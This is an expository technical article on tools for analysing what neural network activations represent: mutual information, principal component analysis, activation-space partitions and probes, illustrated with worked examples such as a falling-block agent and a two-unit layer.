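# Measuring what neural network activations represent: mutual information, principal components and partitions of activation space

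## What is being measured, and the three kinds of tool

An artificial neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer of units combines the numbers it receives from the layer before, and the last layer produces the result, such as a label for a photograph, the next word of a text or a movement for a robot. The layers between the input and the last layer are called hidden layers, and the numbers they produce are called activations. Nobody assigns meanings to these activations. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, and people then have to work out what, if anything, the activations represent.

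Three kinds of tool serve this purpose. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how many bits of information the activations share with some feature of the world. Principal component analysis (PCA) breaks the activations down into directions along which they vary. A partition divides the space of possible activations into regions and treats each region as one state of the network. Elman ran a PCA on the hidden layer of a small sentence-reading network as early as 1991 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026), and Giles and colleagues were dividing the activation space of hidden layers into bins by 1992.

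In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) placed a simulated agent on the bottom row of a grid 20 cells wide and 20 high. Blocks fall towards it, drifting one cell to the left or right at every step. The agent can also move one cell sideways per step, and its task is to catch blocks two cells wide and avoid blocks four cells wide. It has four upward-pointing sensors, with a blind gap of two cells in the middle. A sensor reading from a single moment can show that something is overhead, but not which way it is drifting. The question is whether the network that steers the agent keeps track of the drift somewhere in its hidden layer.

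For one input at one moment, the activations of a hidden layer form a list of numbers, one per unit. This list is the hidden state, M. It is also a point in activation space, which has one axis per unit, so a layer of ten units has a ten-dimensional activation space. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) deliberately treats the whole layer as one random variable, without examining what individual units do.

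The other half of the comparison is a world variable, E, which is a property of the environment or the input that the investigator chooses. In the falling-block world, a trial can begin in 80 ways and lasts 20 time steps, which gives 1,600 states of the world. Marstaller and colleagues reduced these to four yes-or-no variables: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the agent's left or right, whether it is small or large, and whether it is moving left or right.

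### Mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable in bits. If E takes the value e with probability p(e), its entropy is

H(E) = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e).

A block that drifts left or right with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. If nine blocks in ten drift left, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, since a guess of "left" is already usually right. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about E that remains, on average, for someone who knows M:

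H(E|M) = −Σ p(e,m) log₂ p(e|m),

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(E;M) = H(E) − H(E|M) = Σ p(e,m) log₂ [ p(e,m) / (p(e) p(m)) ].

It is zero when E and M are statistically independent, and it can never exceed H(E).

Take a layer with a single unit that is either off or on, and suppose that over many trials it goes with the block's drift like this:

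| | Unit off | Unit on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block moves left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Block moves right | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Before looking at the unit, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the drift. If the unit is on, the probability of "right" is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and the probability of "left" is 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. If the unit is off, the two probabilities are swapped and the entropy is the same. So H(E|M) = 0.72 and I(E;M) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. The value is low for a unit that matches the drift 80% of the time because a coin flip would match it 50% of the time, and mutual information measures only what the unit adds.

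If the two columns are swapped, so that the unit switches on for blocks moving left, the mutual information is still 0.28 bits. This is because any reversible transformation of M leaves the mutual information unchanged, a property on which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby built their analysis. A layer that represents the drift on one unit therefore has the same mutual information as a layer that scrambles it reversibly across a thousand units.

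A high score can also be cheap. Marstaller and colleagues give the example of a digital camera, whose internal states match the scene in front of it almost perfectly, though it has done nothing except store what came in through the lens. To rule out such copies they subtract whatever the sensors already supply. Their measure of representation, R, is the conditional mutual information between world and hidden state when the sensor state S is known:

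R = I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|M,S).

For the camera this is zero, because M contains nothing that S does not.

Conditioning on the sensors can also increase the measured information. Suppose an agent's sensors register the block's exact column, and its hidden state holds the column the block occupied one step earlier. The grid wraps around at the sides and blocks start in every column equally often, so neither column alone gives any information about the drift, and I(E;M) is zero. The two columns together determine the drift, so I(E;M|S) is 1 bit, the drift's full entropy. An investigator who computed only I(E;M) would wrongly conclude that the hidden state is unrelated to motion.

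### Principal component analysis

PCA starts from the hidden states alone. A layer of two units is enough to show every step. Suppose the units respond to four equally common kinds of block as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Block | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large, moving right | 8 | 6 |
| Large, moving left | 6 | 8 |
| Small, moving right | 4 | 2 |
| Small, moving left | 2 | 4 |

The first step is to centre the activations by subtracting each unit's mean. Both means are 5, which leaves (3, 1), (1, 3), (−1, −3) and (−3, −1).

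The second step is to form the covariance matrix C. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the units. Each variance is the average of the unit's squared centred activations, which is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5 for both units. The off-diagonal entries are the covariance of the two units, which is the average of the products of their centred activations, (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3. A positive covariance means that the units tend to rise and fall together.

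The third step is to find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v that the matrix stretches without turning. They satisfy Cv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive this equation from the variance of the data along a direction v of length 1, which is vᵀCv. Maximising that variance with the length fixed gives Cv = λv, with λ equal to the variance along v. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction in which the hidden states spread out most. Each later eigenvector is the direction of greatest spread among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

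Here the first eigenvector is (1, 1), the direction in which both units rise together, and its eigenvalue is 8. The second is (1, −1), the direction in which one unit rises as the other falls, and its eigenvalue is 2. Finally, dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives the explained variance, which is 8/10, or 80%, for the first component and 20% for the second.

Comparing the components with the table shows that the first separates large blocks from small ones, and the second separates blocks moving right from blocks moving left. The hidden state determines both size and drift exactly, so its mutual information with each is 1 bit. The 80 and the 20 measure how far the points move when the size or the drift changes, not how much one can learn about either from the points.

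Users of PCA assume that a large spread signals importance. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) lists this among the method's three assumptions and calls it strong and sometimes incorrect. The other two are that the structure is linear and that the interesting directions are perpendicular. Shlens's counterexample for linearity is a rider on a Ferris wheel. The wheel's angle alone describes the rider's position completely, but PCA cannot recover it because the rider moves in a circle and PCA finds only straight directions.

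The result also depends on the units of measurement, as Jolliffe and Cadima warn. Multiplying the activations of unit 2 by ten makes the first component point almost entirely along unit 2 and explain over 99% of the variance, but leaves the mutual information with size and drift unchanged. Statisticians often avoid this dependence by first dividing each variable by its standard deviation, which is equivalent to a PCA on correlations instead of covariances and generally gives different components. For a neural network, either choice can be justified, since a unit's scale may be an accident of training or may be what gives the unit influence on the next layer.

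PCA is one of several linear decompositions, methods that represent each hidden state as a weighted sum of fixed directions. The best-known recent one is the sparse autoencoder, a small trained network that reconstructs each hidden state from a few directions in a very large set.

### Partitions

Partitioning divides activation space into regions and records only which region a hidden state falls in. The simplest way to do this is binning. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three units. With a threshold of 0.5 on every unit, the hidden state (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes the code (1, 0, 0) and is treated as identical to every other hidden state with that code.

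With the two-unit layer above and a threshold of 5, both large blocks get the code (1, 1) and both small blocks get (0, 0), so the partition preserves the size of the block but not the drift. Finer bins would preserve the drift too, but b bins per unit across n units make bⁿ cells. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 30 bins per unit to compute mutual information, which makes about 590 trillion cells for one of their ten-unit layers, while their networks had only 4,096 possible inputs. Nearly all the cells must therefore be empty, and the choice of bins becomes part of the estimator, the procedure that estimates mutual information from a finite sample. There is no known rule for choosing the right resolution. According to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), the usual practice for recurrent networks is to try several values and see what works.

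Clustering avoids creating a huge number of cells by placing regions only where hidden states occur. In k-means clustering, the investigator chooses the number of clusters, K, and the algorithm searches for K centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from the hidden states to their nearest centres. It starts with K provisional centres, assigns each hidden state to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned states, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each region then consists of all the points closer to its centre than to any other.

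With K = 2, the best clustering of the four hidden states in the table has centres at (7, 7) and (3, 3), with a total squared distance of 8, and it groups the blocks by size. If the algorithm instead starts with its centres on the two large blocks, (8, 6) and (6, 8), the small block moving right is nearer to the first and the small block moving left is nearer to the second. The centres then move to (6, 4) and (4, 6) and stay there. This clustering groups the blocks by direction of motion, but its total is 32. Users of k-means run it from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest total, which is sensible but in this case would discard the clustering by direction. With K = 4, each kind of block has its own cluster, so the clusters distinguish both size and direction.

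Setting K, the number of clusters, too low is especially harmful in a recurrent network. Wang and colleagues describe two hidden states that lead to different next states on the same input. If the clustering merges these two states, the network's transitions appear random even though the network is deterministic.

### What the investigator supplies

To measure mutual information, a researcher must first choose a world variable, such as the block's drift or size, and record its value on every trial. Anything the researcher doesn't think to include goes unmeasured. Marstaller and colleagues acknowledge that their four variables reflect their own view of what matters in the falling-block world and leave out some of what there is to discover. But for each chosen variable, mutual information directly measures how much information the activations carry about it.

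PCA and clustering take only the activations as input. Jolliffe and Cadima describe principal components as defined by the dataset at hand and not in advance. This is useful because a direction or cluster may turn up that nobody expected, but a person then has to decide what it means. In Jolliffe and Cadima's example of nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, the first component weights all nine with the same sign, so they interpret it as overall size. That interpretation is reasonable, but it is their judgement, since the eigenvector contains only nine numbers. Likewise, the labels "size" and "drift" in the two-unit layer came from the left-hand column of the table, which the PCA did not use.

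The division is not strict. An investigator can cluster the activations and then compute the mutual information between the clusters and a world variable, or run PCA and then colour the plotted points by drift. In both cases, the second step uses a named variable.

Like mutual information, a probe relates activations to a variable in the world, but it does so through a particular model. An investigator trains this separate, usually simple, model to predict the variable from hidden states while the network itself stays fixed. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes the probe as a function g from a layer's activations to a property z, and notes that training it can count as estimating the mutual information between those activations and z. He also points out that the score depends on g and its training data as well as on the network.

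A linear probe can read drift from the two-unit layer by subtracting unit 2 from unit 1, with a positive result meaning "right". It cannot always read the direction in which the agent ought to step, which is towards a small block's path and away from a large one's. The agent should step right when a small block moves right or a large block moves left, and step left in the other two cases. The hidden state still determines the answer, so the mutual information is a full bit. But the two "step right" states lie at opposite corners of a rectangle, with the "step left" states at the other two, and no straight line separates the pairs. A linear probe therefore classifies at most three of the four states correctly. A probe with its own hidden layer could classify all four, but then the probe, rather than the network, may have worked out the step. Usable information is the part of the information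 present that a stated family of predictors can extract.

### Carried and used information

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't use that information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses this example to distinguish information from representation. A system can have high mutual information with its environment without any state that functions within the system as being about that environment. Belinkov raises the same difficulty for probes. A probe is trained after the network is finished, for a task the network may never have been trained for, so its success doesn't show whether the network's own predictions depend on the property. They may not, for example, if earlier processing leaves behind information that no later layer uses, as Barez and colleagues mention.

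Carried information is whatever someone could in principle recover from the hidden state, and used information is the part of it that affects the network's output. For each tool, we need to ask whether it finds what the layer carries and whether the network uses what it finds. Some philosophers would reserve the word "representation" for used information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, two of which matter here. The first is that the system must use the information its activations bear about a property to perform its task. The second is that the activations must be capable, at least in principle, of getting the property wrong. The 2025 paper rejects this second criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. Mutual information meets neither criterion on its own. It is an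 average over all cases, and it gives a unit that is reliably wrong the same score as one that is reliably right.

To find out what a network uses, an investigator has to interfere with it. In a knockout, also called ablation, the investigator disables a unit or a direction and observes the effect on the output. Suppose the two-unit layer feeds an output unit that adds the two activations and triggers a catch when the sum is below 10. The sums are 14 for large blocks and 6 for small ones, so the agent catches the right blocks. Replacing both activations with their average removes the second principal component, and with it all information about the drift. The sums and the behaviour stay the same, so the network used none of the full bit that the layer carried about the drift. If the output unit instead subtracts the activations, the network's behaviour depends entirely on the component that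 explains 20% of the variance, and the component that explains 80% has no effect.

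## What can be proved about each method

The two-unit layer in the previous section spread size and drift across both units. This section uses a simpler layer with a separate unit for each variable, so most of the results below are easy to check by hand.

Let A and B be independent variables, each equal to +1 or −1 with probability ½, and let the hidden state be M = (5A, 0.5B). M then has four equally likely values: (5, 0.5), (5, −0.5), (−5, 0.5) and (−5, −0.5). Unit 1 has a variance of 25, unit 2 has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is zero, so the principal components are the two units. The first component explains 25/25.25, or 99.0%, of the variance, and it carries 1 bit of information about A and none about B.

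K-means with two clusters puts its centres at (5, 0) and (−5, 0), for a total squared distance of 1. Grouping the states by B instead would give a total of 100. Two clusters therefore separate the states by A but not by B, and four clusters separate them by both. The full hidden state carries 1 bit of information about each variable.

### The data-processing inequality and invariance

A network computes its hidden state M from its input X, so M can depend on a world variable E only through X. The information that X and M together give about E splits up in two ways:

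I(E;X) + I(E;M|X) = I(E;M) + I(E;X|M).

For someone who already knows X, M adds nothing about E, so I(E;M|X) is zero. This leaves

I(E;M) = I(E;X) − I(E;X|M) ≤ I(E;X).

This is the data-processing inequality: no layer can hold more information about E than the input does. The same argument applies from one layer to the next, so later layers cannot recover information that a layer loses unless some connection bypasses that layer. The loss is exactly I(E;X|M). *Signal Enhancement as Minimization of Relevant Information Loss* (Geiger and Kubin, 2012) calls it the relevant information loss and notes that the losses of successive steps add up. In a network with memory, X has to stand for the whole history of inputs. The falling-block agent's hidden state can hold more information about drift than its current sensor reading does, because it also depends on earlier readings.

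Applying the inequality twice proves the invariance mentioned in the previous section. Let f be an invertible function. Since f(M) is a function of M, I(E;f(M)) is at most I(E;M). Since f is invertible, M is also a function of f(M), so I(E;M) is at most I(E;f(M)), and the two are equal. In the example, the layer still carries 1 bit about A and 1 bit about B if we multiply unit 2 by 100, rotate the axes or pass both units through any strictly increasing function.

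If every layer maps inputs one to one, I(E;M) equals I(E;X) at every layer, both before and after training. Mutual information therefore can't show where in such a network the useful computation happens. The pixels of a photograph already contain all the information about it that the last layer does, but in a form that is nearly useless for a simple decision.

*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) constructs pairs of networks to show that an output's mutual information with the class does not measure how simple the rule for separating the classes can be. In one pair, the inputs fall into four separate regions, two for each class. Both networks' outputs have the maximum mutual information with the class, but a single threshold at ½ separates the classes in one output, while the other needs a more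 elaborate rule.

Another pair of neurons differs in robustness to noise. One class occupies a thin strip along the horizontal axis, from 0 to ½, and the other a thin strip along the vertical axis, from ½ to 1. A neuron that reads only the vertical coordinate separates the classes by a gap of almost ½. If a neuron adds the two coordinates, there is no gap, so a little noise on the input can cause mistakes. In the limit of very thin strips, both neurons carry full information about the class.

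### Language models as one-to-one maps

A decoder-only transformer, the usual architecture of language models, reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, different prompts give different last-position hidden states. This holds even though many of the network's operations discard something. Normalisation, for instance, removes the overall scale of a vector.

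The proof fixes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. Every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around each point, so the distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area in a plane. One choice of parameters that gives the prompts different hidden states rules out the first possibility. If the last tokens differ, the network can pass them through. If the prompts differ only earlier, an attention head can copy information from the first mismatch to the last position. Random initial parameters therefore give the two prompts different hidden states with probability one.

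Nikolaou and colleagues show that training has zero probability of moving the parameters into that set, and so of causing a collision, in any finite number of steps. This is because a step of gradient descent, with a step size between 0 and 1, almost never flattens a region with volume into one with zero volume.

They also searched for collisions directly and found none among 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs) in any layer of any model they tested. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last, compared with a collision threshold of one millionth. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten closest prompts and again found no collisions, this time among more than 343 billion pairs per model. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. Their algorithm needs the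 hidden states at all positions and finds the tokens one at a time, trying candidates until the computed state matches the observed one. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a small change to the proof extends the result from hidden states to the model's next-token probabilities.

The theorem is about real numbers, but computers store activations with finite precision. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than there are hidden states, and some prompts must share a hidden state. People can also cause such collisions deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding (the vector that represents a token at the model's input). Neither exception matters much in practice. For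 ordinary prompts, the last hidden state determines the whole text and therefore every property of it, so layers differ in how easily a probe can extract a given property.

### Why I(X;M) breaks down in a deterministic network

Researchers have often measured the information a layer holds about the input itself, I(X;M), as well as about a chosen world variable. For continuous quantities, the general definition of mutual information goes through partitions. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) gives it as

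I(X;M) = sup I([X]ₚ; [M]_q),

where p and q are partitions of the two spaces, [X]ₚ is the region of p that contains X, and the supremum is the smallest number that no choice of partitions exceeds.

If M is a function of X and has a continuous distribution, then I(X;M) is infinite. To prove this, we can divide the range of M into n regions of equal probability and group the inputs by the region they map to. The group determines the region, so these two coarse variables share log₂ n bits, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 regions and 20 for a million. I(X;M) is at least this large for every n, and n can be arbitrarily large.

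Amjad and Geiger proved that the mutual information between the input and a hidden state of a deterministic network is infinite for almost every choice of weights if part of the input distribution is continuous and the activation function is, for example, a sigmoid, a hyperbolic tangent or a leaky rectified linear unit. Step functions and ordinary rectified linear units are exceptions. An ordinary rectified linear unit outputs zero for every negative input, so it can merge many inputs into one hidden state, and the mutual information may then be finite. *GILBO* (2018) gives the simplest example, a function that keeps only the sign of a number drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. Its output shares exactly 1 bit with the number. Computer arithmetic also merges numbers, but only those that are very close together. Rounding to a 32-bit floating-point number leaves 26 bits per dimension, so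 in practice the "infinite" mutual information is a large finite number that depends on the number format.

Even on a finite dataset, I(X;M) can be the same whatever the network has learned. If the dataset has |D| different, equally likely inputs and no two produce the same hidden state, I(X;M) equals log₂ |D|. For the 4,096 inputs that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used, this is 12 bits. Their published values changed during training because they had binned the activations first, and this started a dispute over whether networks compress their inputs as they learn. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that in a deterministic network with continuous inputs, such estimates can only be interpreted geometrically, as measures of how tightly the hidden states bunch together.

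The loss of information would be real if the network's own activations were noisy or coarse. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Information Decomposition Reveals the Structure of Neural Representations*, trained networks whose activations can take only a few levels. The later layers of such a network receive the rounded values, so they can't use the information that rounding removes. When an analyst bins the activations of an ordinary network, the later layers still receive the exact values.

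The mutual information with a discrete world variable stays finite, since I(E;M) cannot exceed H(E). The layer in the example can carry at most 1 bit about A. But a finite value may still be uninteresting. In a one-to-one layer, I(E;M) equals I(E;X), which an investigator could have computed without looking at the network's activations.

### What PCA optimises

PCA solves a different problem, namely how to reconstruct the hidden states from a few numbers each. Take centred hidden states and project them onto a direction v of length 1. By Pythagoras, the squared length of each hidden state is the square of its projection plus the squared distance from the projection to the state. Averaging over all hidden states gives

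total variance = vᵀCv + mean squared error.

The total variance is fixed, so the direction with the largest variance is also the direction with the smallest error. Eckart and Young proved more generally in 1936 that, among all rank-k approximations of a data matrix, the one built from its k leading components has the smallest squared error. That error is the sum of the eigenvalues left out. In the example, reconstructing the hidden states from the first component alone leaves an error of only 0.25 out of a total of 25.25, but loses B entirely.

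Information theory does not justify keeping the leading components unless one specifies which information matters. Geiger and Kubin (2012), in *Relative Information Loss in the PCA*, measured the share of the total information that PCA discards, counting every bit equally. Keeping all N components loses nothing, because the full PCA is a rotation. For continuous data, keeping k of them loses a share of (N − k)/N, and any other rotation or choice of k components loses the same share. In the example, deleting either unit likewise removes one of the hidden state's 2 bits, although one deletion removes 99.0% of the variance and the other removes 1.0%.

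Multiplying the activations of unit 2 by 100 changes the hidden state to (5A, 50B). The variances are now 25 and 2,500, so the first principal component is unit 2, again with 99.0% of the variance. K-means with two clusters now separates the inputs by B instead of A. The hidden state still has 1 bit of mutual information with each of A and B. If the weights leading out of unit 2 are divided by 100, the rest of the network receives the same signals, so PCA can give opposite rankings for two networks that compute the same function.

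Dividing each unit by its standard deviation, the usual remedy, also removes the ranking in this example. Both units then have a variance of 1 and the two eigenvalues are equal, so any two perpendicular directions can be the principal components, and PCA no longer singles out the directions of A and B.

### What partitions lose

A partition assigns to each hidden state M the label of its region, Q(M). Since Q(M) is a function of M, the data-processing inequality gives

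I(E;Q(M)) ≤ I(E;M).

Cutting a partition's regions into smaller ones never lowers I(E;Q(M)), because each old label is a function of the new label. With fine enough regions, I(E;Q(M)) approaches I(E;M), by the definition of mutual information through partitions.

The guarantee covers only cuts within existing regions. Suppose a unit takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and E is whether the value exceeds 2. One cut at 2.5 preserves the full bit of information about E. Two cuts, at 1.5 and 3.5, make three regions but put the values 2 and 3 together, so only half a bit remains. Running k-means again with a larger K redraws all the borders, so the information is not guaranteed to rise.

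The position of a partition's borders can matter more than how much information the partition discards. In an example from Geiger and Kubin's paper on signal enhancement, a signal S is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a channel adds noise spread evenly between −a and a. When a = 2, the received value X carries half a bit about S, because half of the time X lies between −1 and 1, where both signals are equally likely, and otherwise it determines S. A single threshold at zero keeps only 0.19 bits about S. Two thresholds, at −1 and 1, keep the whole half bit, even though reducing the continuous value X to three labels discards an infinite amount of information about X. Taking the absolute value of X discards only its sign, which is 1 bit, but removes all the information X carries about S.

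The ideal partition therefore depends on E. If no E is specified, we can still ask which partition preserves the most information about the point itself when noise may push it across a border. Linsker answered this in *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network* (1988) for points spread evenly over an area of the plane. For weak noise, the information is approximately the entropy of the region labels minus a penalty proportional to the total length of the borders, so the best regions have equal areas and short borders. When the area is long and thin, the shortest border that halves it runs across the narrow side. K-means with two clusters made this split in the original example, separating the states by A, and it is the right choice if noise is equally strong in every direction.

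### Where variance and information agree

Equal noise in every direction is also the condition under which PCA and mutual information give the same ranking. Let x be a vector of jointly Gaussian signals with covariance matrix Σ, and let a linear unit produce y = wᵀx plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². A Gaussian variable of variance v has a differential entropy (the continuous counterpart of entropy) of ½ log₂(2πev). The variance of y is wᵀΣw + σ², and for someone who knows x it is only σ². Subtracting the two entropies gives

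I(x;y) = ½ log₂(1 + wᵀΣw/σ²).

Linsker derived the general version for many output units in *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems* (1988). If the weight vector w has length 1, the information is largest when wᵀΣw is largest, which happens when w points along the first principal component.

The length of w must be restricted because larger weights would otherwise increase the signal relative to the noise and raise the information without limit. Linsker considered this constraint arbitrary and showed that putting the noise on the input lines instead of the output makes it unnecessary. Larger weights then amplify signal and noise equally, so only the direction of w matters.

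Suppose the two signals in the example, with variances 25 and 0.25, are independent and Gaussian, and each is read with noise of variance 1. Reading the strong signal gives ½ log₂ 26 = 2.35 bits, and reading the weak one gives ½ log₂ 1.25 = 0.16 bits. PCA ranks the two signals correctly, but the weak signal accounts for 1.0% of the signal variance and 6.4% of the information, because information grows only with the logarithm of variance. *Optimal projection of observations in a Bayesian setting* (2017) makes the same point more generally. When the noise is equal in all directions, the leading principal components preserve the most information, but the share they preserve depends on the logarithms of the eigenvalues and differs from PCA's usual error criterion.

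If the noise variance is instead 100 for the strong signal and 0.01 for the weak one, the two values swap, so the strong signal gives 0.16 bits and the weak one 2.35. Mutual information depends on each signal's variance relative to its noise, and PCA of the signals does not measure the noise.

Geiger and Kubin give two examples with three noisy sensors and two sources. In the first, the sensors receive the first source, the sum of both sources and the second source, all with equally strong Gaussian noise. The principal component with the smallest variance then contains only noise, so dropping it loses no information about the sources. In the second, the first two sensors each receive one source of variance 1, the third receives only noise, and the noise variances are 1, 2 and 3. The sensors' total variances are then 2, 3 and 3, so reducing the data to two principal components removes the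 first sensor, which is the most informative, and keeps the third, which contains only noise.

For a world variable E and a hidden state M that are jointly Gaussian, there is a linear method that always agrees with mutual information, but it is not PCA. Canonical correlation analysis looks for a weighted sum of the components of E and a weighted sum of the units of M that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the correlations of these pairs are ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, then

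I(E;M) = −½ Σ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²).

In the Gaussian case, the pairs are independent of one another, so their contributions add. A correlation of 0.5 contributes 0.21 bits and a correlation of 0.9 contributes 1.20. Rescaling a unit's activations does not change the correlations, so this formula, unlike PCA, does not depend on the units of measurement.

Real activations are seldom Gaussian, but the formula is easy to compute, so people use it anyway. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained networks to predict the next step of time series from systems such as the chaotic Lorenz attractor. Each network had a fixed recurrent layer of 500 units that fed a smaller trainable layer. Rajpal and Goodman reduced the states of the smaller layer to three principal components and applied a Gaussian formula equivalent to the one above,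 for example to measure how well the three components predict their own next values. They state that the Gaussian assumption captures only linear dependencies, so the result misses any nonlinear relation among the three components. It also misses any information in the discarded components.

The formula can overestimate or underestimate the true value. Unit 1 of the example is 5A, which has a correlation of 1 with A, so the formula gives infinitely many bits when the true value is 1 bit. For the next variable, the formula gives zero bits, but the true value is also 1 bit.

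### Information that only the pair carries

Let C = A·B, so that C is +1 when A and B agree and −1 when they differ. Knowing only A doesn't help predict C, because B is equally likely to be either value, and the same holds for knowing only B. The two units together therefore carry 1 bit about C even though each alone carries 0 bits, which is called synergy.

The hidden states that share a value of C lie at opposite corners of a rectangle, as with the agent's step direction in the previous section, so a threshold on a weighted sum of the units gets at most three of the four cases right. C is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the units, so the Gaussian formula gives zero mutual information. Neither principal component carries any information about C on its own. The k-means cluster labels carry no information about C with two clusters and the full bit with four.

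Redundancy is the opposite of synergy. If a layer's two units both equal A, each gives 1 bit about A, and the pair still gives only 1. Synergy raises the information in a pair above the sum over its units and redundancy lowers it, so the two can cancel. For example, let D be a third variable like A and B. Suppose one unit registers both A and B, the other registers both A and D, and the target is A together with the product B·D. Each unit gives 1 bit about the target (the value of A), and the pair gives 2. A layer with A on one unit and B on the other, and with A and B together as the target, gives the same three values without any synergy or redundancy.

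Partial information decomposition, the method that Ehrlich and colleagues use, aims to separate such cases by dividing the mutual information into parts that single units supply, parts that several units each supply and parts that only a group supplies. Mutual information alone does not determine the sizes of these parts, so the user must also choose among several competing definitions of redundancy. Another problem is the number of parts, which is 7,579 for five units and more than 7.8 million for six. Ehrlich and colleagues summarise them by the average number of units that someone must observe together to obtain a piece of the information. This average is 1 if single units suffice. For a target like C, spread over two units with eight levels each, it is 1.89 instead of 2, which they attribute to their definition of redundancy. In their networks with coarse activations, trained to recognise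 handwritten digits, the average fell from layer to layer and during training.

Rajpal and Goodman calculate how much information their three components carry about the components' own next values, then subtract the sum of the information that each of the 500 recurrent units carries about those values. This sum ignores redundancy, so a bit that 100 units share counts 100 times. As a result, the difference can be negative even when the units hold synergistic information. Rajpal and Goodman therefore use it only for comparisons between networks and between stages of training.

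The division into synergy and redundancy also depends on the axes. Replacing the two units of the example with their sum and difference is an invertible change, so I(C;M) stays at 1 bit. The sum takes the values 5.5, 4.5, −4.5 and −5.5, one for each combination of A and B, so it determines C by itself, as does the difference. The bit that was purely synergistic is now purely redundant.

Finally, consider two networks that share the original hidden layer. The first outputs the sign of unit 2, which gives B regardless of A, and the second outputs the sign of unit 1. Their activations are identical on every input, so PCA, clustering and mutual information must give the same results for both: 99.0% of the variance along A, two clusters that separate A, and 1 bit each about A and B. Setting unit 1 to zero would leave the first network's outputs unchanged but make the second network's output the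 same for every input.

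## How well mutual information can be estimated from activations

The layers in the previous section had known probabilities, so a formula gave their mutual information exactly. For a trained network, an investigator usually has only a sample of N inputs, each with its hidden state M and its value of the world variable E. An estimator uses this sample to estimate the mutual information in bits.

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) point out in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that mutual information stays the same under any reversible transformation of the activations, but that no finite-sample estimator for continuous variables has this property for all such transformations. Every estimate therefore depends partly on the coordinates in which the network represents information.

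### Counting

The simplest method is to sort the hidden states into bins, count how often each bin occurs together with each value of E, and put the frequencies into the formula for mutual information. If the activations are discrete, each activation pattern can serve as its own bin.

Entropies computed from sample frequencies are too low on average. If someone tosses a fair coin twice, half the time both tosses agree, and the frequencies give an entropy of 0 bits. Otherwise they give 1 bit. The average estimate is half a bit, although the true entropy is 1 bit. For a variable with K possible values and a large sample of N observations, the average shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits.

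Mutual information equals H(E) + H(M) − H(E,M). If E has K_E values, M has K_M codes and every combination can occur, the joint entropy has by far the most values and the largest shortfall. Subtracting it makes the mutual information too high, by about

[(K_E K_M − 1) − (K_E − 1) − (K_M − 1)] / (2N ln 2) = (K_E − 1)(K_M − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

Ten binary units have 1,024 possible codes. With ten classes and 60,000 inputs, the bias is 0.11 bits, which is small compared with the log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits that the layer could hold about the class. With 1,000 inputs, the formula gives a bias of 6.6 bits, which exceeds that maximum, so the approximation no longer holds and the estimate is worthless. If the 1,024 codes are equally likely and independent of the class, the true mutual information is zero, but the average estimate from 1,000 inputs is about 2.6 bits. This is because most codes in such a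 sample occur only once or twice, and a code that occurs once appears to determine the class perfectly.

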